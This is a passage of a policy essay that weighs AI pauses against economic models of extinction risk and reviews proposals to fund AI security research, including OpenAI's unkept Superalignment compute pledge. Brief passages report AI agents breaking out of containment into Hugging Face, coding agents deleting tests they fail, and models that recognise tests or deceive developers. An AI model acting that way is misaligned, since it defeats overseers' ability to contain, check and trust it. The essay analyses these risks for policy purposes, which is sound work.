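Barnett accepted that a global police state would be better than an imminent AI catastrophe. But he wanted strong evidence that a catastrophe was imminent before giving anyone such powers, and he did not think that evidence existed in 2023.

### Halts that do not end

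In the same essay, Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Governments might ban it outright, as many have banned human cloning. They might extend a temporary pause, as Germany did after the 2011 Fukushima accident, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear power became a complete phase-out. Or they might regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it. Barnett's example was American nuclear power, where the law allows new plants but capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

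He expected governments to extend an AI pause by default because, like Ball, he doubted that anyone could prove an advanced system safe. Meanwhile the overhang would grow, so the reason not to lift the ban would get stronger each year.

Bostrom also describes how a halt could be extended repeatedly if healthy, middle-aged people always make the decision. They have time to wait a few decades, so they postpone superintelligence. By the time they are old, a new group of healthy, middle-aged people has taken over and also prefers to wait. Competition between countries would normally prevent this, but an international body with sole control over AI would not face that pressure. The treaty that best prevents cheating is therefore also the one most likely to last too long.

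Past halts have varied in how long they lasted. The pause on recombinant DNA research ended after seven months, the pause on gain-of-function research after three years, and Bush's limits on stem-cell funding after eight. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in 1958, and the Soviet Union and then the United States resumed in 1961, but a 1963 treaty banned tests above ground with no end date. That ban was arguably a success, so a halt can be open-ended without being a failure, but it becomes a mistake if it outlasts the danger.

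MIRI's team believes that governments can shorten a long halt more easily than extend a short one, whereas Barnett's German example suggests that extending one can be easy. A permanent ban is less likely for AI than it was for cloning, because AI has hundreds of millions of users and very rich companies that would lobby for its return. But nuclear power also had customers and wealthy companies. A halt that ends on a published date unless lawmakers vote to renew it would reduce the risk of a permanent ban, but would make it easier to restart development too soon.

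### Jones's trade between growth and survival

Economists who compare these costs with extinction usually imagine a single decision-maker who wants to maximise everyone's well-being over time. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that a journal published in 2024, begins with a very simple case. Each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but brings a 1% chance that everyone dies. Another year of use is worthwhile if

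yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

where the value of a year of life is in years of consumption. Standard estimates put a year of American life at about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so the value is about 6. The risk therefore costs 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, while the growth adds 10%. Society should use the AI. If the yearly risk were 2%, the cost would be 12%, and society should not use it at all.

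As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so at some point society should stop running the AI. The timing depends on risk aversion, which economists express as a number. If risk aversion is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Jones found that society should then run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If risk aversion is 2, well-being can rise only to a fixed ceiling, and society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

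In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a one-time risk taken when people adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The second row shows why even infinite wealth may not be worth much risk. On Jones's figures, an average American's well-being is 6 on a scale that stops at 7. Infinite wealth would add one point and extinction would take away six, so the gamble would break even at an extinction risk of one in seven, or 14%. But ordinary growth would deliver about half the gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

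The last column rises so sharply because extra years of life do not lose value in the same way. If AI halved the death rate, life expectancy in the model would double from 100 to 200 years. People would then be risking their lives to gain more life, and a risk of more than one in four could be worth taking even for cautious people.

People differ in how much risk they would accept, so it also matters who decides. Jones notes that the entrepreneurs building AI may be more willing to gamble than most people. Poor people may have more reason to accept the risk than rich people, because extra income improves their lives more.

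Jones does not present his results as advice to governments. He leaves out the possibility that society could wait while researchers reduce the risk. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extends the model by adding the option to pause. Houlden corrected a coding error in August 2025 and then found that some pause was optimal in certain cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is worse because it also ends humanity's future, and they would accept less risk than his table allows.

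### Growiec and Prettner's stricter limit

Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question about AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They assume that the economy grows by 1.75% a year without this AI and by 30% with it, but that there is some chance the AI takes over and kills everyone at once. Their baseline uses a risk aversion of 1.5 and discounts future benefits by 3% a year. Under these assumptions, society should build the AI only if the risk of extinction is below about 0.28%.

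Their limit falls from about 45% at a risk aversion of 1 to about 0.001% at 2. The authors prefer values above 1 because most studies of individual behavior support them, though they admit that nobody knows whether such studies reveal how much extinction risk humanity would accept.

They also consider AI that turns dangerous later. If extinction were certain but delayed, the baseline society should build the AI only if people would survive at least 196 years after the takeover. If the danger kept rising as people consumed more, society should never build it.

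Growiec and Prettner ask how much consumption society should give up to remove the danger if nobody can stop AI development. For this calculation they set risk aversion at 1, which produces lower figures than their preferred value. They find that society should be willing to give up 87.5% of its consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. It should be willing to give up at least 10% to remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance 50 years later. Jones has since studied the spending question, and Gilson (2026) reports that he also thinks current spending is far too low.

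These percentages are the most it would be worth paying for safety, not estimates of what safety would cost. They assume that a payment could eliminate the risk. If alignment is as hard as MIRI believes, no amount of money would do that soon, and the large percentages would support a halt more than spending on safety. Growiec and Prettner call for immediate and substantial increases in safety research, and say the problems must be solved before an AI takeover.

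### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with a fatal heart condition, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. Surgery could kill the patient immediately, but refusing it means a shorter life. The patient should therefore weigh the two risks and may want to wait for a better surgeon.

His simplest calculation counts only people alive today. On average they have about 40 years left. If superintelligence stopped ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. When x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it lengthens the average life if

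(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever x is below about 97%. The answer depends on the size of the medical gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. The table, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows the best delay if future years count as much as present ones.

| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 95% risk today |
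|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| A tenth | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| Half | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

When research makes no progress, waiting achieves nothing, so people should go ahead with superintelligence even at a 95% risk. But with a 3% discount for future years, centuries of extra life count for much less. In that case, if research makes no progress and the risk is 50% or more, the best choice is never to build it.

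He expects research to go fastest once developers have a system capable of superintelligence and can study it before release. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years. MIRI's plan, by contrast, would stop development before anyone had such a system. His approach assumes that developers could keep the finished system contained while they tested it, and OpenAI's failure to isolate its agents in July is a reason to doubt this.

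The calculation gives different results for different people. Old, sick or poor people have less to lose by hurrying, while healthy young people have more time to wait for a safer system. Patients normally consent to the risks of an operation, but superintelligence would impose its risks on everyone, including people who had not consented. Bostrom does not present his results as a policy recommendation, and he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent". Häggström is 58, so he has more to gain from haste than most people, but he fears that the AI race will kill him before he turns 65.

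### Why the answers differ so much

Growiec and Prettner's limit is very low partly because they assume life is already very good. Their formula gives life no value at a subsistence level of consumption, and their published limits are consistent with people now consuming about 47,000 times that level. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, subsistence would then be less than a dollar a year. At a risk aversion of 1.5, such a person already has 99.5% of the well-being that unlimited wealth could bring, so growth can add very little to it.

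The same assumption makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's work. Using Jones's value in their baseline raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Their claim that AI must be almost completely safe therefore depends on a value of life much higher than standard estimates. But 16% is well below the risk that MIRI expects, and close to the range that some less pessimistic researchers, such as Hubinger, estimate.

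Bostrom's 97% result depends on people living for centuries. Growiec and Prettner leave that benefit out of their main calculations, and Jones's limit on acceptable risk, at a risk aversion of 2, rises from 4.9% to 29% when he includes just a halving of the death rate. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would soon end ageing should therefore give little weight to Bostrom's figure.

Bostrom also leaves out people who are not yet born, because he is asking what is best for people alive now. In 2003 he calculated that, if future people count fully, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point could justify delaying new technology by more than 10 million years, and he has not disproved that argument. Governments usually care much more about living citizens than about distant generations, but few would deny that the end of humanity is worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

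His short delays also depend on too high a death rate. He assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, because an average of 40 remaining years implies that rate if the risk of death never changes with age. The actual rate is about 0.8%, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people are not yet old. If the rate were 1%, to allow for the ageing of people now alive, his formula would lengthen the eight-month delay in the table to almost nine years. A fairly long halt can thus make sense even for someone who cares only about living people and expects superintelligence to cure ageing.

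That result still requires researchers to cut the risk by a tenth every year. Jones leaves such progress out, Growiec and Prettner ask only what it would be worth, and Bostrom tries a range of rates without evidence for any of them. If security research achieved nothing during a halt, everyone who expected to resume afterwards would have borne the losses from the delay and still faced the same risk.

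## The case for a fixed budget for security research

A halt would give security researchers time but no funding. Supporters of a security budget want to fund their work now, whether or not a halt ever comes, and let development continue in the meantime. Some would prefer a halt but see the budget as the most they can get. Philip Fox, who works on AI policy at the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin, made their argument in March 2025, when governments were losing interest in regulating AI.

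### When stronger measures lack support

*When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) begins with the 2008 financial crisis. A Citigroup employee spent more than a year warning his superiors about risky mortgages, and Warren Buffett had warned publicly about derivatives in 2003, but neither bankers nor regulators listened until it was too late. Fox sees the same pattern in social media and expects it in AI: a product spreads because it makes money, some insiders think it is dangerous, and politicians have little to gain from acting while the public is paying attention to other things.

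Like MIRI, Fox expected AI companies to become harder to restrain as the economy came to depend on them. He thought they had reason to speed this up before the public took notice, for example by working with armed forces. He expected some shock to alert the public within one to three years, but feared that the companies would have more bargaining power by then.

His answer was to ask governments for far more money for alignment research, which he defined broadly enough to include most security research. Governments could grant this without a public campaign. Hardly anyone favours cyberattacks on power grids or engineered pandemics, so he thought the parties would have little to fight over. So few people work in the field that a modest sum should make a large difference. Countries without frontier AI could take part, perhaps in return for access to models, and joint research might set a precedent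 for cooperation between the United States and China.

Fox accepts that the research may fail, since alignment may be impossible, or possible only to a degree that isn't enough. But he argues that if a large, well-funded effort got nowhere, governments would learn something they need to know before choosing harsher measures. This should appeal to supporters of a halt, but research programmes rarely fail on a particular day, and if one has produced little after five years, its researchers can always ask for five more. For failure to change policy, the fund's founders would have to write down at the start what the research must show, by what date, and what governments will do if it doesn't.

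The shock came 16 months after Fox wrote, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The public is no longer indifferent, but Washington and Beijing have declined to slow down. Fox's argument still holds, because it depends only on stronger measures being out of reach, whatever the reason. His hope of avoiding party politics looks weaker now that Trump has called the idea of AI taking over a hoax. Funding for defence against hackers would probably still pass easily, but funding for research on keeping control of AI may not. Settling for money also carries a new risk, because a government under pressure to restrain AI could point to the fund as proof that it had acted.

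### The Global Alignment Fund

Fox proposes a Global Alignment Fund, with governments as its first backers. He took the 11 countries that had set up or promised public AI safety institutes, including the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and India, whose economies together produce about $60 trillion a year. Spending on research and development (R&D) ranges from 0.65% of national income in India to 4.93% in South Korea, and he assumed that governments provide about a fifth of it. Each government would give the fund 1% of what it spends. Fox doesn't state an average for R&D, but 3% reproduces his result:

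$60 trillion × 3% × 20% × 1% = $3.6 billion a year

He compared this with a rough estimate of worldwide spending on alignment. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the field's funding, estimated that charities, companies and universities spent no more than $176 million a year on research. Fox added $100 million for the public institutes, then a generous margin for error, to reach an upper limit of $400 million. The fund would therefore have raised the total almost tenfold and cost the 11 countries six cents for every $1,000 they produce.

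The United States accounts for about half of that $60 trillion. If it stayed out, the fund would shrink to somewhat under $2 billion, which would still have been several times the spending Fox found.

The Alignment Project, an international coalition led by Britain's AI Security Institute, already funds alignment research on a much smaller scale. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that the Canadian research organisation CIFAR committed $1 million to the project in February 2026, and that four Canadian projects joined with grants of up to $165,000 a year. Canada's economy is a little over $2 trillion, so at Fox's average rate Canada would contribute at least $120 million a year.

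### What the field receives now

AI safety funding has grown quickly from a small base. McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017. The newest figures come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of charitable funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion |
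| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Six smaller funders | $20–30 million | $50–60 million |
| Total | About $550 million | About $1.8 billion |

Many of these numbers are guesses. For instance, the bulletin gets Longview's 2026 figure by doubling what Longview moved in the first half of the year. Some money is counted twice, because large funders give to smaller ones. Much of the money pays for things other than research. The OpenAI Foundation's programme covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports campaigns for speed limits and liability laws. But the table leaves out governments and the AI companies' own security teams, whose budgets outsiders mostly can't see.

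Even if all $1.8 billion went to research, it would be about 25 cents for every $100 that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are spending on buildings and equipment this year. But it is much more than Fox's $400 million. His fund would now roughly triple the total, so the claim that a small public contribution would transform the field has become somewhat weaker in less than two years.

Another argument for public money is that it would make the field less dependent on a few donors. More than half of the field's expected funding comes from Coefficient Giving, and two people, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, supply most of its funds. If they changed their minds, the field would lose much of its income at once. A legislature could also cut a budget written into law, but it would have to do so in public.

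Charitable giving may soon grow much further. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) anticipates a possible "funding shock" and cites an estimate of $370 billion in philanthropic assets, enough for $37–100 billion of giving a year across all causes. Only part of that would reach AI safety, because donors have other interests and hold assets they can't quickly sell. If even a twentieth did, it would be $2–5 billion a year, as much as the Global Alignment Fund.

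### A third of research budgets

Fox's sum is based on what governments could easily afford, while other proposals are based on what companies spend on making AI more capable. The best known comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in May 2024. The paper calls on big technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. Its 25 co-authors include Bengio and Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

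They argued that the market won't close the gap by itself. Companies can usually build more capable models by training bigger ones, but more computing power alone does not make a model honest or its reasoning readable, and some weaknesses get worse with size. Only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. They admitted that nobody knew whether research could solve these problems in time, but they thought more work might make progress because few people had tried. If it did not, they wrote, "extreme governance measures" would be needed. This is close to Fox's point about informative failure.

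Their third covers more than security research, including work on bias, on representing the values of different populations, on tests for dangerous abilities and on defences against AI-enabled attacks. They also wanted governments to use prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if somebody invents it. Both pay only for results, so they suit problems where a judge can recognise a solution, such as building a monitor that catches a known kind of cheating. They are poorly suited to aligning superintelligence because, as MIRI stresses, few people could tell whether a proposed solution worked.

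A third of a $100 billion development budget would be $33 billion, about 18 times what charities expect to give in 2026. The appeal had no visible effect on the companies. In November 2026, campaigners were still asking companies for a first firm commitment of this kind.

### How much would be worth paying

A third is a round number that does not come from any estimate of the benefits. Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who had earlier worked out how much extinction risk AI's benefits could justify, tried to calculate a figure in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks what share of its income a country should spend each year to make that AI less dangerous.

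One argument for funding security research compares AI with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of its output to measures against a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk, and many experts think the danger from AI is at least that high. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. By that standard, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person.

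The right amount also depends on what the money achieves. If s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, Jones shows that the best choice satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending to reduce it rises by 1%. The value of life is what a person's remaining years are worth, measured in years of consumption, and is about 180 for an average American. With a risk of 1% and a deliberately low effectiveness of 0.01, multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of life gives 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8% of its income on reducing the risk.

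In his full model, the effectiveness of spending depends on the amount spent. Extinction can happen once, after ten years, with a 1% probability if nobody spends anything to prevent it. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The model counts only people alive today. Under these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how that share changes when one assumption changes.

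| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. For the United States, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, about 170 times what the charities expect to give.

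That figure does not show that research laboratories should receive $310 billion. Jones counts any costly measure as spending, including slower development, and the 4% in his Covid comparison was mostly lost business activity. More importantly, he had to assume how effective the money would be, because nobody has measured it, and the best budget was zero in a third of his runs.

Jones's formula also applies to people far more pessimistic than he is, because it depends on how many percentage points of risk money can remove. In his main case, money removes half of a 1% risk, or 0.5 points. Someone who shares MIRI's view that extinction is 90% likely, and thinks money could remove only a hundredth of that risk, would still expect it to remove 0.9 points. With the other assumptions unchanged, the best share of GDP to spend is then about 22%. Doubting that security research will work is therefore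 not enough reason to oppose the budget. A pessimist would need to think the money useless, or harmful because it creates false confidence or speeds up AI. MIRI would add that a halt could remove far more risk than research could, an option Jones leaves out by assuming that AI will be built.

This argument does not depend on caring about distant generations. Shulman and Thornley reach the same conclusion about catastrophes in general, arguing that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending to prevent them. Growiec and Prettner estimate an even higher willingness to pay.

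### Ways to set the budget

Suppose a law required the industry to spend $10 billion a year on security research while it spent $100 billion on development. If development spending then doubled every year, the fixed sum would soon be tiny by comparison. The table compares the fixed sum with a rule that reserves 10%.

| Year | Development spending | The fixed $10 billion as a share | A 10% share in money |
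|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100 billion | 10% | $10 billion |
| 1 | $200 billion | 5% | $20 billion |
| 2 | $400 billion | 2.5% | $40 billion |
| 3 | $800 billion | 1.25% | $80 billion |

Doubling every year is only a little faster than the four largest American companies' capital spending is growing now.

Whether the shrinking share matters depends on how security research works. If it consists mainly of a few people having good ideas, $10 billion buys as many ideas in the third year as in the first. If it consists mainly of experiments on the newest models, the cost rises with the size of the models. Researchers also have less time to study each generation before the next one arrives. Gan (2026) takes the second view in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In his model, progress in safety depends on the share of computing power that safety research receives rather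 than the amount.

Setting the budget as a share of development spending has its own problems. Nobody could recruit eight times as many good researchers in three years, so a large part of the $80 billion would have to go to compute. The budget would also fall whenever development spending fell. Under a complete halt, a 10% share would be zero, just when supporters of the halt would most want the research to continue. Lawmakers could avoid this by setting a minimum sum as well as a share.

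Governments could collect or direct the money in several ways.

| Design | What happens as AI spending grows | Who chooses the research | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | Nothing | Depends on the law | Becomes marginal |
| Share of R&D spending | Grows at the same rate | The company | The company can relabel other work |
| Share of compute | Grows with the company's chips | The company | Relabelling, and it pays no salaries |
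| Tax on chips | Grows with chip sales | The government | Lawmakers may spend the revenue on something else |
| Tax credit | Grows only if companies choose to do more | The company | Rewards work they would have done anyway |
| Public fund | Depends on each year's vote | The fund's reviewers | Outsiders need access to frontier models |

In the last line of his paper, Jones raises the idea of a tax on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI. Because a handful of firms make nearly all advanced chips, a government could collect it at a few points. As a rough guide to the rate, a levy of about 0.5% on all the capital spending of the four American companies would pay for Fox's fund, while raising 1% of American GDP would take more than 40%. The lower rate would hardly affect the pace of AI development, but the higher one would slow it sharply. The tax would also fall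 on a hospital buying chips to read scans, unless the law exempted it.

Fox mentions tax credits, an idea from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, as an alternative to grants. Credits would be easier to pass than a new tax, but they leave total spending up to the companies.

Anthropic is trying a different way to make a budget grow with the industry. In October 2026 it promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and up to 2% more each time the company's value rises by half, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The company has not reserved the money for security research, and the causes it named include the effect of AI on jobs. A security fund built this way would have a conflict of interest, because its budget would depend on the success of the company whose products its researchers were meant to question.

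#### Shares of what?

Percentages from different proposals are hard to compare because they are shares of different totals. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives the example of a company that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for security research and 45% for customers. Security research then gets 5% of all compute but 9% of R&D compute.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests spending at least 25% of all compute on safety research, as part of a plan to slow development. If Gan's company found the extra 20 points by serving fewer customers, security research would have 25 points and capability research 50, which gives security research the one-third of R&D that Bengio and colleagues asked for. If it took them from capability research instead, capability research would fall to 30 points and security research would get 45% of R&D. A law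 that set only the percentage of total compute would let the company choose, and any company in a race would take the compute from its customers.

Gan's model suggests that even this version could greatly reduce the danger without delaying any new capability. He assumes that full-speed development would take 18 months to reach AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If customers gave up about 11.5% of the services they would have received in that time, and the company used the freed compute for security research, the chance would fall to 51%, which is still very high. If the chance started at 25%, it would fall to 14%. These numbers depend on judgements that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, including how quickly research makes AI safer, so they illustrate how a budget could help but are not reliable estimates of how much.

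#### Spending early or waiting for a signal

Gan also finds that the company should use more of the security compute at the start, because what researchers learn early reduces every later danger. Several proposals would wait instead. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, would set thresholds for automated AI research and move resources only once a company crossed one. Even then, the company could meet the rule by spending more on new applications instead of safety.

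ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on LessWrong, would tie the commitment to Epoch AI's capability index, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% is borrowed from nuclear power, where safety often takes 20–30% of a plant's capital cost. The trigger comes from a comparison of disasters. The worst AI attack so far did perhaps $3–6 billion of damage, and the Chernobyl accident did $700 billion. If every five points on the index doubled the possible damage, AI would reach Chernobyl's scale about 36 points above Astra, at 205. The author calls the doubling rule "heavily simplified and inaccurate", and says 25% would be far too little by then, because models that outperform top experts may arrive at about 210.

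Waiting for a signal before funding security research is politically easier, since a company that doubts the danger can agree to a rule it expects never to apply. But security researchers need time to train and run experiments, and a company that waits has to find them when its models are improving fastest. A small budget now, with larger increases at set capability levels, would reduce that problem.

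### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the most ambitious promise so far. In July 2023, it set up its Superalignment team with a four-year deadline and dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). The New Yorker later estimated that this could have been worth more than $1 billion.

The team never came near the promised 20%, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They said the team got its chips through the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Most of them thought the trouble grew worse after November 2023, when the team's co-leader Ilya Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Sutskever had been the only member with enough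 influence to argue for the team's share. When he and the other leader, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, about 25 people were left on the team.

In 2026 the New Yorker reported, in passages quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, that four people who had worked on or with the team put its real share of the company's compute at between 1% and 2%. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest chips. Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, who told him the commitment had never been realistic. He called the promise "a pretty effective retention tool". The researchers believed the company was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

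The wording would have made a breach hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and nearly all of it in the fourth. On the last reading, the team's actual share was on schedule, and nobody could have shown a breach before 2027. OpenAI also said in the announcement that it expected "many teams to contribute", so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company.

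The promise was also a fixed amount, though most people understood it as a share. It covered 20% of the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and none that it bought afterwards. If OpenAI's computing capacity had doubled every year, the team's share of the total would have fallen to 2.5% by the fourth year on the most generous reading, and to about 0.6% on the 5% reading.

One company's broken promise doesn't show that all such budgets fail. Nobody outside OpenAI had the right to inspect its books, no law required it to keep its word, and the people who made the promise decided each quarter whether to keep it. A budget set by law could fix all three problems, but it would still need a definition of security research that companies could not stretch to cover other work.

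### Relabelling

A company can meet a quota by renaming work it already does. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example company that uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for R&D that adds little capability, 4% for classifiers that watch for misuse, and 19% for customers, with the rest idle or in small categories. Suppose a law required the company to spend 10% of its compute on security research, and its 4% of other R&D counted. The company could make up the other six percentage points by reclassifying less than a tenth of its capability research. If the law also counted the misuse classifiers, which are a running cost of serving customers, the company would need to reclassify only two points.

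Few of these reclassifications would be outright lies, because some safety work also makes a product easier to sell. Training a coding agent not to delete the tests it fails is one example. After OpenAI's Superalignment team broke up, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that its safety work would centre on rigorous testing of models in development. A careful company would do much of that testing before any product launch, and a generous auditor could count all of it toward the budget.

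Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also makes models safer. They want companies to log every job their chips run, with its owner, its data and the hours it used, and to publish a breakdown perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check the breakdown, and companies would describe about 30 of their non-capability projects, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. They want companies to eventually publish the results in financial reports, where a false statement has legal consequences.

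The proposal is mainly a way to limit capability research, and it works better for that than as a minimum for security research. Under the strict rule, a promising safety project that also made models more useful would not count towards the quota, so a company would have a reason to replace it with one that had no effect on the models. An auditor could give partial credit instead, but would have to judge how much of each project was about safety while knowing far less about it than the company.

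Enforcing a quota for security research also requires counting a company's total compute. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any rule on how companies use compute fails if some of the compute goes unmonitored. A company could make its security share look larger than it was by renting chips from another firm and leaving them out of its accounts.

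Dean and Larsen concede that a determined company could defeat their basic scheme, but they think an auditor making extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, the error is larger than the 4% their example company uses for R&D that adds little capability. An auditor could then confirm that a company had met a 25% quota, give or take a few points, but could hardly tell whether one had raised its share from 4% to 8% as promised.

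A public fund avoids most of this, because its reviewers decide what to pay for before the work begins and have no product to sell. An inspector can also check a list of grants more easily than millions of hours of chip time. But the fund's researchers would depend on the companies for access to the newest models, and a company that disliked their findings could make that access slow or expensive. Lawmakers could make access a condition of selling AI to the government. Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to require access for outside auditors from the start of a model's development, and the same rule could cover the fund's researchers.

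## What security research has achieved and whether more money would buy more

Funding security research is worthwhile only if researchers can turn the money into safety. So far they have made the most progress on problems where a computer can check the answer, such as proving that a piece of software will not crash, and much less on predicting how a powerful model would behave in situations its developers never tested.

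### What the money pays for

The table divides the field into five kinds of work.

| Kind of work | What researchers do | How they can tell whether it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Reward a model for behaving as its developers intend | They watch its behaviour, but good conduct in tests may not last |
| Interpretability | Read a model's internal workings to learn why it gives an answer | They alter one part and see whether behaviour changes as predicted |
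| Testing | Set tasks that could reveal dangerous skills or intentions | They often can't be sure, because a model may recognise a test |
| Protecting model files | Stop thieves from copying the numbers that make up a trained model | They hire people to attempt a theft, though a real one may leave no trace |
| Defensive cybersecurity | Find and repair weaknesses in software | A program can often check the repair |

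Companies already have good reasons to fund some security research. A thief who copied a model's file could run the model without the developer's monitors or sell it to a competitor, and customers want secure software. A company gains much less from finding out that its best model might deceive it, so public money would probably add the most in testing and interpretability.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

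Programmers often look for bugs by fuzzing, in which one program feeds another millions of odd inputs and waits for a crash. Fuzzing cannot rule bugs out, because nobody can try every input. Researchers can rule out particular kinds of bugs with formal verification. They state a property in mathematical language, for instance that a program never writes outside its own memory, and prove it for every input the statement covers. Formal verification used to be too slow for ordinary software. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a small operating system.

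Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) describes a faster way to verify software. Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that other programs use. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into mathematical statements. It then proved that 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds in data, would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. Where Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the new version.

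Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs average about 1.5 million lines for each library. That is too much for anyone to read, but nobody needs to if the checker is sound and the original statements are right. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that ordinary tests had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Another was in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files.

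The libraries may still contain bugs, because each proof covers only particular properties and inputs up to a set size. All the proofs are for single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V chips, and they assume a simplified model of Linux. Most phones and servers use other chips, so engineers would have to adapt the proofs to the compiled code those devices run.

This work could probably absorb more money quickly, because computers do most of it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, by the blogger astrangeattractor, recommends verifying small, widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines as a lower-risk investment, with a plan for getting people to adopt the verified versions. Getting people to adopt verified software may be harder than verifying it. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026) that Anthropic's project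 had found a great many software weaknesses, but that programmers had patched almost none of them. He found the data odd and objected that Anthropic would not release details.

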